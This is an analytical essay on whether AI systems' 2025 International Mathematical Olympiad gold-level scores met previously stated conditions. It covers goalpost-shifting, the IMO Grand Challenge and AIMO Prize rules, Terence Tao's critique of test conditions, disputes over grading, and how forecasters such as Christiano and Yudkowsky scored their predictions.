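Ruth's defense of her double standard depends on what a driving test measures. Examiners use the test as a proxy because they can watch half an hour of driving but not the next forty years. Psychologists have the same problem with intelligence, memory and anxiety, which nobody can observe directly. According to *What is Intelligence?*, a University of Salzburg computer science lecture, "you cannot measure a construct, only an operational definition of it". Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure.

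A test can measure something well in one group and poorly in another. A child who wins a spelling contest has almost certainly read a lot, because most children learn thousands of odd spellings by reading. A spell-checker would win the same contest with a list of words. Suppose someone in 1950 had sensibly said that a machine would have to be well read to win a spelling contest. It would be silly to insist today that this person call the spell-checker well read, because their mistake was about what spelling requires.

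The opposite error to excusing a shifted goalpost is holding people to a proxy after everyone has learned that it measures less than they thought. This punishes people for learning from the result and discourages them from naming tests in advance, since they might have to defend a bad test indefinitely.

But a goalpost shifter would also say "the test wasn't valid after all", and could say it after any result. A refined objection is supported by evidence against the test besides the fact that a machine passed it. There is plenty of such evidence in the spell-checker's case, since anyone can open the program and find the list, or ask it what a story is about and get nothing. Ruth can point to a recording of the empty streets. Someone who can offer only the machine's success as proof that the test was too easy is reasoning in a circle, because they assume machines can't do the real thing, then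 conclude from this machine's pass that the test didn't measure it.

If a machine passes a test, either it has the ability the test was meant to measure or the test failed to measure it. A skeptic who vouched for the test and denied that the machine had the ability still has to concede being wrong about one of them, and needs evidence to say which.

### Groups and individuals

A group of skeptics can move the goalposts without any member changing position. For example, five driving instructors might each name a different thing that a self-driving car will never do: pass the written test, park, pass the road test, drive on a motorway at night, or cross a mountain pass in snow. The car then passes the written test and learns to park, and the two instructors who were wrong stop commenting, perhaps because they are embarrassed or have lost interest. A reporter who wants a skeptical comment can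 now call only the other three, whose obstacles are harder on average than those of the original five. To someone who reads the paper every year, "the instructors" seem to keep asking for more, though each of the three is saying what they said at the start.

We have more reason than usual to expect such a spread in AI. Meaningness' *How should we evaluate progress in AI?* argues that the field has always borrowed its ideas of progress from at least six others: science, engineering, mathematics, philosophy, design and spectacle. These criteria don't fit together, so people disagree sharply about which results are important. An engineer may want a tool that works every day, while a philosopher may want to know whether the machine understands anything. A machine can satisfy the engineer without answering the philosopher's question, even though neither has changed their standard.

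The charge of shifting a goalpost therefore requires two statements by the same named person, one from before the result and one from after it. Most arguments about AI don't meet that standard, yet it lets a few people off too lightly. Someone who falls silent hasn't shifted a goalpost, but hasn't conceded anything either. And when several people rely on one argument, a result that defeats it counts against all of them. If the instructor who was worried about parking and the one with the mountain pass both argued that cars can't judge distances, the parked car counts against both, even though only one of them had mentioned parking.

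Enthusiasts can shift goalposts too, usually by making the standard easier to meet. Suppose Leo, who sells the car, had promised that it would pass the road test without help. It passes after a remote operator takes the wheel twice, and Leo says that learners get a bit of help from their examiners too. He has relaxed his own standard. You can tell by asking the same five questions, because he hasn't conceded that the car needed help, and he wouldn't pass a teenager whose mother had taken the wheel.

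He can also keep the same test but claim that passing it shows more than he first said. Before the test, he said a pass would show that the car could handle ordinary streets, but afterwards he says it shows that the car "understands the road". The arithmetic that applied to Ruth also applies to him. If he would have blamed a failure on bad weather, he can't treat a pass as a triumph.

A third move is to set goalposts on someone else's behalf, by claiming after the car has passed the road test that the skeptics had always demanded that test. Ruth had demanded it, but an instructor who had said only that this year's cars drive badly had not.

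## Did the 2025 result meet the conditions set for it?

Before July 2025, two groups had published rules for deciding when a machine had won olympiad gold. The IMO Grand Challenge proposed its rules in 2019, and the AIMO Prize, a $10 million fund from XTX Markets, proposed different ones in 2023. Neither OpenAI's model nor Google DeepMind's met either set, mainly because both companies kept their systems private. Meeting both would have required two versions of every proof, because the Grand Challenge required proofs in Lean and the AIMO Prize requires prose that people can read.

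People also argued about whether the systems had taken the exam under conditions similar to a student's. Terence Tao raised most of the doubts in a post that named neither company.

### The IMO Grand Challenge

De Moura and the other organizers put these proposed rules on the project's web page:

- The system receives the problems in Lean and answers with proofs in Lean. Both 2025 systems read the official wording and wrote prose, so neither met this rule.
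- Lean must be able to check each proof in 10 minutes, which the organizers thought was about as long as a human judge needs. The 2025 systems produced no Lean proofs to check.
- A proof earns full marks or nothing. The 2025 systems would have lost nothing by this, since each had five complete solutions and a zero.
- The system gets 4.5 hours for each set of three problems, like the students, but may use any amount of computing power. Both companies said they had kept to the time.
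- The system may not consult the internet. OpenAI said its model had no access, and there is no sign that Google DeepMind's did.
- The system must be open-source, easy to reproduce and public before the first day of the contest. Neither was.
- The score must be high enough for a human gold medal. Both systems reached the cutoff exactly.

Members of the Lean forum went through much the same list on July 21, 2025, the day Google DeepMind announced its score. Thaman (2025), in *gdm claims gold medal*, was impressed but counted two of the four criteria, Lean and reproducibility, as unmet. A member posting as Ad Astra suggested that the committee could relax both. Ad Astra argued that the purpose of Lean was independent verification, which the IMO's graders had now provided. Thaman answered, "you cannot waive off the pre-agreed upon criteria post-hoc". Buzzard, who was on the Grand Challenge team,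 then wrote that the intent was "absolutely to demand the use of interactive theorem provers and open source methods".

Thaman's principle is sound, but "pre-agreed" is too strong. The organizers had called their rules "only a preliminary proposal" and promised to seek a broad consensus on how to encode the problems. They don't seem to have reached one. In *Suggested formalization conventions*, Myers (January 2025) offered his own way of stating olympiad problems in Lean, without knowing whether anyone still planned to run such a contest.

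Selsam, one of the founders, had also said four years earlier that a result like this would count. Rute (2021), in *The Aim and Timeline IMO Grand Challenge*, suggested that the project's central question was whether a computer could get a gold medal and what that would take. Selsam agreed. He wrote that it would be "absolutely amazing" if a team won with problems and proofs in ordinary language, and he bet the committee would agree "that the grand challenge has been won". He also expected trouble with the open-source rule, because the winner might be some organization's only billion-dollar model, and the organizers would then have to adjust the rules.

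So Ad Astra's proposal wasn't invented to suit the winners. But Selsam was only guessing what his colleagues would decide, and in 2025 one of them, Buzzard, decided otherwise. The published rules support Buzzard's position.

Buzzard's opinion of the Lean format was more mixed than his 2025 message suggests. In November 2023, in the forum thread that Renshaw had started about the AIMO Prize, he complained that many olympiad problems ask the contestant to determine something, such as all the numbers with a certain property, rather than to prove a given statement. He had never worked out how to put such problems into Lean, where a machine could answer "the set of all numbers with that property", which is true but useless. He concluded that ordinary language was the better idea. In 2025 all five problems outside geometry were of this kind, as Myers (2025) pointed out in *IMO 2025 problem statements*,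 so that year's exam would have suited the Grand Challenge's format badly. Buzzard's 2025 message doesn't contradict his earlier view, because it was about the purpose of the 2019 rules, not about which format worked better.

OpenAI's announcement, discussed in the forum thread *openai claims imo gold medal*, said that its model had "achieved a longstanding grand challenge in AI". That is fair if it means the question Selsam and Rute agreed on, but false if it means the project called the IMO Grand Challenge, as readers who had heard of the project could easily assume. Eric Wieser, a member of the Lean forum, didn't think anyone was claiming to have met the project's conditions. OpenAI had turned down an offer that came close to those conditions. Noam Brown, one of its researchers, said that the IMO had offered the company Lean versions of the problems months earlier, and that it declined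 because it wasn't planning to use Lean.

The lack of Lean proofs matters less than the lack of openness. Lean was required to check whether a proof was correct, and expert readers can do that for five proofs of a few pages each. But nobody outside OpenAI could rerun its model, see how often it failed, or find out what help it had received.

### The AIMO Prize

The organizers of the AIMO Prize thought the prize could be "a new Turing Test". Both 2025 systems met its requirements for the format of problems and proofs. But the $5 million grand prize requires a gold-level performance in a competition the organizers have approved, and the winner must have shared the model publicly by the time of the award, according to AIMO Prize's *About the Prize*. For a smaller prize in 2024, the winning teams had to share their code, methods, data and model parameters publicly, according to AIMO Prize's *The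 Progress Prize*. Neither company published any of these for its gold-level system.

This rule is less strict than the Grand Challenge's, because a company could win first and publish afterwards. It would still have kept most large AI companies away, as Rute predicted as soon as XTX announced the prize. In Renshaw's thread, Rute imagined a tech company winning gold and publishing in *Nature*, "but it doesn't count since it relies on proprietary components", after which other teams would rush to reproduce the result in public. Renshaw thought that would be a good outcome. Someone who said in 2025 that a private model couldn't win the prize was therefore applying a rule whose effect people had discussed 20 months earlier, rather than adding a new condition.

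None of the perfect scores in 2026 appears to have won the grand prize. Chen reports that RedNote promised to release dots-note-3.0 as open source "in the near future", without giving details, but does not mention the prize. Releasing the model would satisfy at least part of the sharing rule, but RedNote's result would still need to come from an approved competition.

### Tao's seven changes

Shortly after the contest, Tao warned against treating a task as something AI either can or cannot do. He wrote that what a system can achieve varies by "several orders of magnitude" depending on its resources, the help it gets and how people report the results. He asked readers to imagine a team leader who relaxes the olympiad's rules in seven ways, so that students who might not always reach bronze under normal conditions could reliably win gold. The companies have disclosed enough to check most of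 his list, though almost everything below comes from their own statements.

| What the team leader changes | OpenAI, 2025 | Google DeepMind, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the students more time | Not by the clock | Not by the clock |
| Rewrites the problems | No | No |
| Allows tools, books or the internet | No | Supplied a collection of worked solutions |
| Lets the students work together | Not disclosed | Ran several lines of reasoning at once and combined them |
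| Gives hints or steers the students | None reported | Gave general tips on olympiad problems |
| Submits only the best attempt | Not disclosed | The system weighed several solutions before answering |
| Withdraws silently if the students fail | Could have done so | Probably could have done so |

Tao's first two changes fit AlphaProof's silver-level run in 2024 much better than either gold-level run. Even so, elapsed time doesn't show how much thinking went into an answer. Tao also imagined a machine that gives the students months of thinking while only 4.5 hours pass outside. A company can get much the same effect by running more computers, and OpenAI credited its result partly to "test-time compute scaling", which means using more computation while the model is answering. The Grand Challenge's rules expressly allowed this, so anyone who objects to it is asking for a stricter test than the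 one the Lean enthusiasts wrote.

Google DeepMind's worked solutions are harder to judge because the company said only that Gemini had "access" to them, which could mean before the exam or during it. Students also study old solutions and a coach's tips, but they can't bring notes into the exam. The company put its tips in the model's instructions, which is more like letting a student bring in a page of notes. Although general tips can't solve an olympiad problem, using them this way breaks the rules set for students.

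Silent withdrawal doesn't help anyone write a proof, but it makes such systems look more reliable than they are. If ten companies try and only the two that succeed say so, the public sees two sets of correct proofs and none of the eight failures. The concern applies most clearly to OpenAI, which ran its own test and could have kept quiet about a bad score. Google DeepMind had arranged for the IMO to mark its answers, but no published rule required it to announce a failure.

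One reply to Tao was that nearly all high-school students would still score about zero with all this help, unless it included a proof assistant, an internet search or a hint that gave the solution away. That is surely right, and it shows that the conditions don't explain the whole result. But it doesn't answer Tao, who was talking about students already near a bronze medal. Such students could solve two or three more problems with help that would be useless to a beginner. The changes in conditions therefore cast doubt on whether the systems were as good as a human gold medalist, but much less on whether they could prove hard theorems.

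Some readers thought Tao was making excuses. A commenter in the thread about OpenAI's announcement said Tao had gone from appreciating AI to "denial", though a later comment called the word too strong. A month before the contest, on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Tao had described a proposal for an AI olympiad. AI systems would get the same problems, time limit and judges as the students, and would have to write in ordinary language. When Fridman said he hoped to see this at the next IMO, Tao replied, "It won't happen this IMO", because AI's performance was "not good enough in the time period". He also objected that AlphaProof had taken extra time and that people had translated its problems.

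Tao had asked for equal conditions before the result, and his July post didn't change that requirement. He was probably talking about the event when he said it wouldn't happen, but the reason he gave was a judgment about ability, and the result went against it. Google DeepMind's entry came close to what he had described in June, with the same problems, IMO markers, ordinary prose and, by the company's account, the same time limit. Tao conceded none of this in his post. He wrote that he would not comment on self-reported results unless the method had been public before the competition, and added that he had no single result in mind. That is a reasonable policy for a scientist, but it also let him avoid saying that he had underestimated the machines.

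### Choosing the best attempt

The most specific complaint was about best-of-n, in which a model generates several solutions and submits only the best. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* compares this to several students who work separately, then meet and hand in only their best solution. Human scores would probably rise too if contestants could do this.

Tao told Fridman that a model with a 10% chance of going wrong at each step is very unlikely to finish a 20-step proof. Its chance is 0.9^20, or about 12%. With 32 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds rises to about 98%. But the attempts may not be independent, since Petrov and colleagues had found that models tended to repeat the same wrong approach. The system also has to pick out a successful proof from the 32 attempts, and models had been bad at judging their own work.

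MathArena had already used best-of-n when it tested public models on the 2025 problems, with each model writing 32 solutions to a problem and choosing one for human graders to mark. Even so, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 13 points, Grok-4 scored 9, and GPT-5, which came out after the contest, scored 16, so all three missed bronze. Best-of-n may have contributed to the gold-level scores, but it can't explain them unless the private models were already much better than the public ones, or better at choosing.

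It also matters who chooses which attempt to submit. A student may try four ideas on scrap paper and write up only the fourth. A system that discards its own failed attempts within the time limit is doing something similar on a far larger scale. It would be cheating if a person who knew the answer chose the attempt, or if someone graded every attempt and kept the best mark. Nothing public suggests that either company did this, but OpenAI has not described its selection method, so outsiders can't rule it out.

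### What better checking could do

Huang and Yang (2025) soon gave Tao's warning about assistance a practical test in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*. They took the same public models that had missed bronze and built a routine in which a model checks and repairs its own proofs. With this routine, and without web search, code or any other tool, each model solved five of the six problems.

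The model first writes a solution and tries to improve it. A second prompt then tells it to grade the solution and report every error or gap without fixing any. The model can review this report to remove false alarms before it revises the proof, and then the checking starts again. Huang and Yang accept a proof only if it passes five checks, and they abandon an attempt that keeps failing. They think the routine helps partly because it lets the model reason for longer. Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 tokens, or fragments of words, per request, and it almost always used them all on the first draft.

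At first they also gave Gemini hints on two problems. They told it to solve problem 1 by induction, which means proving a statement for one number and then showing that it carries over to the next. For problem 2 they told it to use coordinates, which turn geometry into algebra. Contestants know both methods well, and neither hint contains an answer. But choosing a method is part of solving a problem, and Gemini had help that no student gets, because people who had seen the two problems chose the methods for it.

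Huang and Yang later removed the hints, changed nothing else, and got correct solutions to both problems using more computation. They concluded that the hints had saved effort without adding an ability. The evidence supports this, but they didn't work under exam conditions, since they ran the routine as many times as it took, with no 4.5-hour limit. They also give their accuracy as 85.7%, which is 36 points out of 42, although five complete solutions are worth 35.

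The best support for the routine comes from MathArena, which ran the published code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a 2025 competition for university students. The contest took place after Huang and Yang released the code, so they could not have tuned it to the problems. With the routine, the model's score rose from 57.7% to 94.5%, and its rank among 434 human participants rose from 92nd to third.

This is almost exactly what Tao had described, a contestant below bronze who reaches gold level when the format changes. But it also weakens the skeptics' use of his point, because the model did all the mathematical checking itself, and once the hints were removed, people supplied only a procedure and general instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro was already public when the contest began, so it couldn't have learned the solutions in training. Public models' low scores that July understated what they could do with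 more time and a good procedure.

### Who marked the proofs

OpenAI chose three graders, who marked each proof independently, and it announced a score only when all three agreed. The graders didn't have the IMO's confidential marking schemes, but those mostly deal with partial progress, so they matter less for the five complete solutions OpenAI was claiming.

Google DeepMind had a stronger claim, because IMO coordinators had marked its solutions and the IMO's president, Dolinar, had confirmed the result. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, called the results "officially graded and certified". Some of the people who marked the students' papers objected to such language. A volunteer who helped set and grade the contest wrote in *IMO 2025* (2025) that claims of official grading were "misrepresentations at best". The volunteer argued that consulting a couple of coordinators is very different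 from marking through channels that the heads of problem setting and coordination have endorsed.

*A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes company representatives walking around the closing party with laptops, asking coordinators to mark solutions on the spot. Marking this way leaves out most of the usual coordination, including the discussions among markers that keep the marks consistent. The coordinator also said that no formal agreement or regulations governed how AI systems took part, and pointed out that a student's zero on a problem is still published.

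Neither grader says which company brought the laptops, so their accounts don't show that Google DeepMind's marks were awarded at a party. Dolinar's confirmation is good evidence that they weren't. But he was vouching for the answers, not for how the company got them, and The Sun's *humans outperform ai at top maths contest despite gold level scores* reports that he acknowledged this limit himself. Secret human help would have seriously breached any of the rules discussed here, but there is no evidence of it, and the public models' later success means it isn't needed to explain the result.

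Under strict marking, either system could still have missed gold, since neither had a point to spare. That is a good reason not to make much of the medal, but it hardly affects the mathematics, because a proof worth 6 points out of 7 is nearly always a correct argument with a small omission. Both companies published their solutions, so anyone can check the marks. Dolinar said graders found Google DeepMind's solutions "clear, precise and most of them easy to follow". OpenAI's were clumsier, but a commenter who read those for problems 1, 4 and 5 thought all three would probably earn full marks.

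People also argued about the timing of the announcements. The grader complained that one company announced its score within an hour of the students receiving their medals. OpenAI said it had spoken to an IMO board member and waited until after the ceremony, as asked. The timing may well have been rude, but it doesn't affect whether the proofs were right.

### What changed in 2026

The next IMO had tighter rules for AI entrants, with a deadline for answers and, according to Xiaohongshu, no human intervention and grading by the organizers. These rules address several of the changes in test conditions that Tao described, including extra time and human steering, and the complaint about companies choosing their own graders. They don't limit computing power or stop a system from choosing among its own attempts.

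Outsiders such as Cline and Deedy Das could also run strong models themselves, so they had less need to trust the companies. Paid access does not make a model open-source, so it would not satisfy the Grand Challenge's rule, but it does let other people repeat the result, which was one of the rule's purposes. AxiomProver meets the demand for Lean proofs and also does its own translation, which the Grand Challenge did not require.

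Cost changed the most. Petrov and colleagues spent $203 testing o1-pro on the USAMO, where it scored dismally. Sixteen months later, Cline's gold cost 12 cents. The two exams differ, and Cline's marks were generous, but even if a fair attempt costs 50 times as much, that is $6. Tao's time machine was supposed to be "expensive and energy-intensive", but by 2026 a gold-level score no longer required that kind of expense.

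AI companies can still withdraw without the public knowing. The grader who objected to "officially graded" had wanted an arbiter outside the companies to set and publish the conditions. In 2026 the organizers took over part of that job, but the public reports list the companies with perfect scores and not the number of others that entered and did badly.

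## What had forecasters expected, and how did they say they would update?

Most people who doubted AI before July 2025 never gave a probability. But Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had been at the 2008 IMO, gave AI an 8% chance of winning gold and wrote three years in advance how much he would change his other beliefs if he was wrong.

His opponent was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The two were arguing about whether AI would advance smoothly or in sudden jumps, and they had trouble finding a question they disagreed on that would be settled within a few years. The olympiad question would be settled in that time, unlike several events Yudkowsky had named that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years or a company spending $10 trillion to train one AI model.

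### The forecast

In November 2021, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave the IMO Grand Challenge about an 8% chance of being won by 2025. Yudkowsky doubled that to "at least 16%". Christiano started at 4%, then went through the exams from 2011 to 2020 and imagined how a very impressive theorem-proving program would do on each. Gold looked unlikely in four of those years, tough but possible in four, and within reach in two. He had forgotten how often a contestant could skip the two worst problems and still win gold.

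Christiano (2022) published the final figures that February in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave 8% to an AI system winning gold in any of the four contests from 2022 to 2025, and 4% to one solving the hardest problem in any of them. The system had to exist before the contest and keep to the time limit. They dropped the Grand Challenge's open-source rule because Yudkowsky disliked it, calling it a "foolish little real-world obstacle", and Christiano didn't care about it.

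Christiano also specified in advance which problem would count as the hardest. It would be problem 6, unless that was geometry, or unless it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. In those cases it would be problem 3. He expected machines to solve many geometry and algebra problems by lengthy calculation, however hard people found them.

The rule made a difference in 2024, when AlphaProof solved problem 6. That problem was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, so problem 3 counted as the hardest, and AlphaProof didn't solve it. (AlphaProof had also taken days, which would have disqualified it anyway.)

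Some readers thought Christiano's two figures were too close together. One of them, a 2016 silver medalist who had served on the jury of another hard contest, pointed to the 2015 IMO. This reader argued that five of its problems suited a machine, so a specialized system might score 35 points while being far from able to solve the sixth, a combinatorics problem. On the 2025 IMO, two AI systems scored 35 and failed to solve problem 6, which was also combinatorics, but they were general language models rather than the specialized solvers the reader had in mind.

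### The promised updates

Christiano said that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI (roughly, AI powerful enough to remake the economy) by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. It might also raise his probability of a "hard takeoff", in which AI far surpasses human ability in a short time, from 30% to 50%. If a system won gold in only some of the years and never solved the hardest problems, he would update in the same direction, but by less. Silver or bronze wouldn't change his estimates, since he considered them much more likely than gold.

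Four years without gold should have lowered his probability from 25% to 23.7%, by the same arithmetic as for Ruth, the driving instructor: 0.08 × 40 + 0.92 × 23.7 = 25. So he was promising a large update if AI won gold, which he thought unlikely, and a very small one if it didn't.

### Which contest counted

Yudkowsky and Christiano had not agreed on a single deadline. Yudkowsky had spoken of "the technical capability existing by end of 2025", while Christiano's condition was a system built before the contest. A model released in November 2025 that solved the July problems might satisfy Yudkowsky's wording but not Christiano's.

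Traders were soon arguing about this on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a play-money prediction market that would pay out if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. Early in 2025, some traders thought a new model should count if it solved the 2024 paper without ever having seen the questions. Others objected that a model trained after a contest might have learned the published solutions. Christiano agreed with the objectors and said he would judge only by the 2025 contest.

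Shortly before that contest he posted a much longer set of terms. The proofs could be formal or in prose. The system could write any number of candidate proofs, as long as it chose one to submit. Partial credit wouldn't count. A company could mark its own answers if the marks looked defensible, and he didn't want to "quibble with 6 points vs 7 points". But it couldn't make a hundred separate attempts at the exam and report only the one that won, or adjust the system after seeing the problems. If a company wouldn't say how long its system had run, and the design seemed to benefit from a lot of computing, he would assume it had run for more than 4.5 hours.

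Christiano accepted best-of-n and private grading, which many people later complained about, even though he had the most to lose by doing so. He also said he would have given 10% rather than 8% if late attempts at the 2025 problems had counted. He thought Yudkowsky would not be crazy to claim victory on such an attempt, though in that case the two "just weren't predicting the same event".

The dispute didn't matter, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced their scores within a week of the exam. According to a comment under Christiano's 2022 post, the market resolved to yes "with Paul confirming".

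Christiano had given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem. In 2025 that was considered to be Problem 6, and neither system solved it. AI systems solved all six problems in 2026, as GMA News reported, but by then the four-year window had closed. Mowshowitz (2025), in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, thought the failure on Problem 6 left the bet less than clear-cut, because so much of Christiano's doubt had been about the hardest problem. That describes Christiano's doubt fairly, but it is too generous as a ruling on the bet, since he had given a separate probability for gold and lost on it.

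### Did Christiano update?

He did move, a long way past what he had promised, but probably not because of the gold.

By 2023, Christiano already put the chance of powerful AI at 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040, according to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Paul Christiano*. He had earlier said that a gold medal would raise his forecast to 40% by 2040, and he reached that figure two years before an AI won one, though the two forecasts may define powerful AI slightly differently. In May 2023 he also wrote that a gold that year would make him expect transformative AI "well before 2030". A reader asked how this fit with his earlier statement that a gold would move him to 40% by 2040. One answer is that a gold in 2023 would have been stronger evidence than one in 2025, because it would have meant faster progress.

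In November 2026, Christiano gave a far higher estimate. He told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the chance of superintelligence within a year was "maybe a 1/3", unless developers slow down. The evidence he cited was recent and was not about the olympiad. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, he cited hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month, and a finding by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems.

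He doesn't seem to have published new figures for 2040 or for a hard takeoff just after the 2025 contest, so nobody can check whether he updated then as he had promised. It would be harsh to hold that against him, because his promise described how a person in February 2022 should react to gold, and by July 2025 a good part of that evidence had already come in. AlphaProof's silver-level score alone had made gold much less surprising. If he had already made most of the promised update by then, the gold result called for only the remainder.

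Without a promise of this kind, it is hard to say what an update should look like. Mowshowitz called the 2025 results "a big deal" that should make people revise their models of the future. A few weeks after the gold medals, and after the release of GPT-5, his own expected date for very powerful AI had moved modestly later, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Zvi Mowshowitz on Longer Timelines, RL-induced Doom*, although he considered progress to be on trend. That reasoning may be sound, since GPT-5 could have disappointed him more than the gold impressed him. But he had given no figures beforehand, so outsiders can't separate the two effects.

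### What one bit is worth

Christiano proposed to settle up in "epistemic credit", measured in bits. The credit is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two forecasters gave to the actual outcome, so one bit means the winner gave it twice the probability the other did.

Yudkowsky earns log₂(16/8) = 1 bit if AI wins gold, while Christiano would have earned log₂(92/84), or about 0.13 bits, if it hadn't. If you had trusted the two men equally beforehand, gold would move you to 67% against 33% in Yudkowsky's favor. Four years without gold would have moved you to about 52% against 48% in Christiano's favor.

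These uneven payoffs are fair because Christiano expected to collect his small prize far more often. If the true chance of gold had been 8%, Yudkowsky would have lost about 0.04 bits on average (0.08 × 1 − 0.92 × 0.13). If it had been 16%, he would have gained about 0.05. Each man gets his best expected score by stating the probability he believes. To win back what he lost on this question, Christiano would need about eight similar ones where the event didn't happen.

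Yudkowsky never gave a probability for the hardest problem, so Christiano gets no credit for his 4%. If Yudkowsky had doubled that figure too, to 8%, Christiano would have gained log₂(96/92), or about a sixteenth of a bit.

Even one bit may be too large an update. Christiano's post at first recommended the 2:1 weighting outright. A reader replied that a factor of about 1.05 would be more sensible, given how little work either man had put into the question, and Christiano largely agreed and moved the recommendation to a footnote. The calculation compares two guesses that each took a few hours at most, but people want to know whose general picture of AI is better, and someone with a good picture can still make a careless guess about olympiads. Yudkowsky, at 16%, also thought that gold probably wouldn't happen.

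### The 2022 tournament

A few months later, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected the same kind of forecast from a much larger group of 169 people. Some were experts in fields such as AI or climate, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters put the probability of gold-level performance by July 2025 at only 2.3%, while domain experts put it at 8.6%, close to Christiano's figure.

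By the same calculation, the experts earn log₂(8.6/2.3), or 1.9 bits. If there had been no gold, the superforecasters would have earned about a tenth of a bit. Three other AI questions came out the same way, on how well language models would do on MATH (competition problems with short answers), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

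| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Credit to the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 1.2 bits |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 1.8 bits |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 1.1 bits |
| IMO gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 1.9 bits |

The total is 6 bits, which would absurdly mean trusting the experts about 65 times as much as the superforecasters. Adding up the bits assumes that the four questions are independent tests, but they are close to being one test repeated. Anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 was likely to be wrong about all four.

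The tournament also asked about subjects other than AI, and on those the experts were no longer more accurate than the superforecasters. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. The experts expected the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity to fall to $3.50 a kilogram by 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Over the 38 questions settled so far, the two groups were about equally accurate.

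Forecasters' accuracy on these questions was also nearly uncorrelated with their views of the long-term risks, which were the tournament's main subject. So predicting the olympiad result well doesn't give a forecaster much more authority on whether AI will be dangerous in 2100, and this applies equally to Yudkowsky, with his one bit of evidence.

It's still fair to say both groups were badly surprised by AI. An event with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 tries, and this one came alongside three other surprises in the same direction. The simplest explanation is that both groups misjudged the speed of progress.

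### Metaculus and the markets

After the result, a list of old predictions, which Mowshowitz reproduces, circulated online as proof that nobody had predicted it. In July 2021, the median forecast for when an AI system would win IMO gold was 2043. It moved to 2029 in July 2022, 2028 in July 2023 and 2026 in July 2024. The list gives the "final result" as 2025.

The figures appear to come from the Metaculus question *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021), but the list omits the condition that the AI be open-source. Neither of the 2025 systems was open-source, and forecasters were still answering the question after the contest, with an estimate of August 15, 2026. Some of the gap between the early medians and 2025 may therefore reflect doubt that a company would give away its best model, rather than doubt about AI's mathematical ability. It is hard to say how much, because many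 people probably answered without noticing the condition.

In November 2025 DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2, a model whose weights anyone can download, and it reached a gold-level score on that year's problems (Willison 2025). The problems had been public for four months by then, so this is a weaker result than sitting the exam fresh. Even so, Metaculus's March 2025 median of 2026 looks rather good for the question forecasters were asked. The 2021 forecast was bad, but forecasters moved it 14 years earlier over the following twelve months, three years before any machine won gold.

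The Manifold market had no open-source condition, and its price moved much more. In its first days in February 2022, one trader pushed the price down from 58% to 40%, which was still far above Christiano's 8% and Yudkowsky's 16%. By early 2025 the price was as high as 85%. One trader who bet against gold that spring argued that AlphaProof couldn't do combinatorics, had been lucky with problem 6 in 2024, and had needed days to solve problems when the rules allowed only hours. On July 12, three days before the contest, the price was 45%. It jumped to 93% when OpenAI announced its score.

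Mowshowitz wrote that prediction markets had thought gold "unlikely", which is only just true, since traders who had watched the field for years put the chance at 45%. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI was more confident than they were. Those who had made forecasts in 2021 or 2022 and not revisited them had the strongest claim to be surprised.

A cash market on the same event moved in the opposite direction. Its headline question, *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, was one any reader would have answered yes in July. But its rules named the Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize as the deciding sources, and neither had declared a winner. Traders eventually sold "yes" shares, each worth a dollar if an AI system had won, for a tenth of a cent. That price reflected their view of the rules rather than their forecast of AI's abilities.

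### The $500 bet

*I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a simpler wager, made in 2023. The bet was at even odds, so the bettor must have thought gold more likely than not. Michael Vassar, a former head of Yudkowsky's institute, took the other side. The conditions were those of the Metaculus question without the open-source rule, and the system had to be tested on the most recent IMO, which made it harder to win with memorized solutions. Mowshowitz agreed to judge any dispute. On these terms, the July 2025 result won the bet with one IMO left before the deadline.

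Vassar asked him beforehand what he would conclude if AI didn't even come close. He answered that he would conclude that searching for proofs was much harder than searching for moves in Go, that superintelligence was further off than he had thought, and that progress probably depended on better search methods rather than bigger computers.

He was less careful about what winning would mean. He wrote that once machines beat humans at math, "there won't be anything else fundamental where we're still better". The bet couldn't show that, because someone who took Vassar's side might have believed only that three years was too short, and could pay the $500 without changing their mind about anything fundamental. Several readers said so at the time. One thought that proving a major theorem would take quite different abilities from winning an IMO. Another expected AI systems that were extremely good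 at mathematics and incompetent at most other things. Both objections were on record two years before the result, so neither was invented to explain it away.

The bettor had a good reason for wanting people to commit to a forecast. He thought many had never considered the question and were in a "superposition state", where they could hear any result without being surprised. Writing down a number in advance prevents this, even if the forecast is poor.

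### Timing and insight

A forecaster who gives an event an 8% chance should expect to be surprised about one time in twelve. But people can give that same forecast for different reasons. One might think a machine can't have an original idea, another might doubt that any company will bother, and a third might think 4.5 hours is too short. Gold in 2025 counts equally against all three forecasts, but very differently against the reasons behind them.

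In 2022, Christiano called the bet "mostly just a brute test of a particular intuition" about a field he had never worked in, and said it didn't bear much on deep facts about intelligence. He and Yudkowsky were hopeful about similar methods for proving theorems. Part of Christiano's reasoning was that few people had invested in the area, but that later changed.

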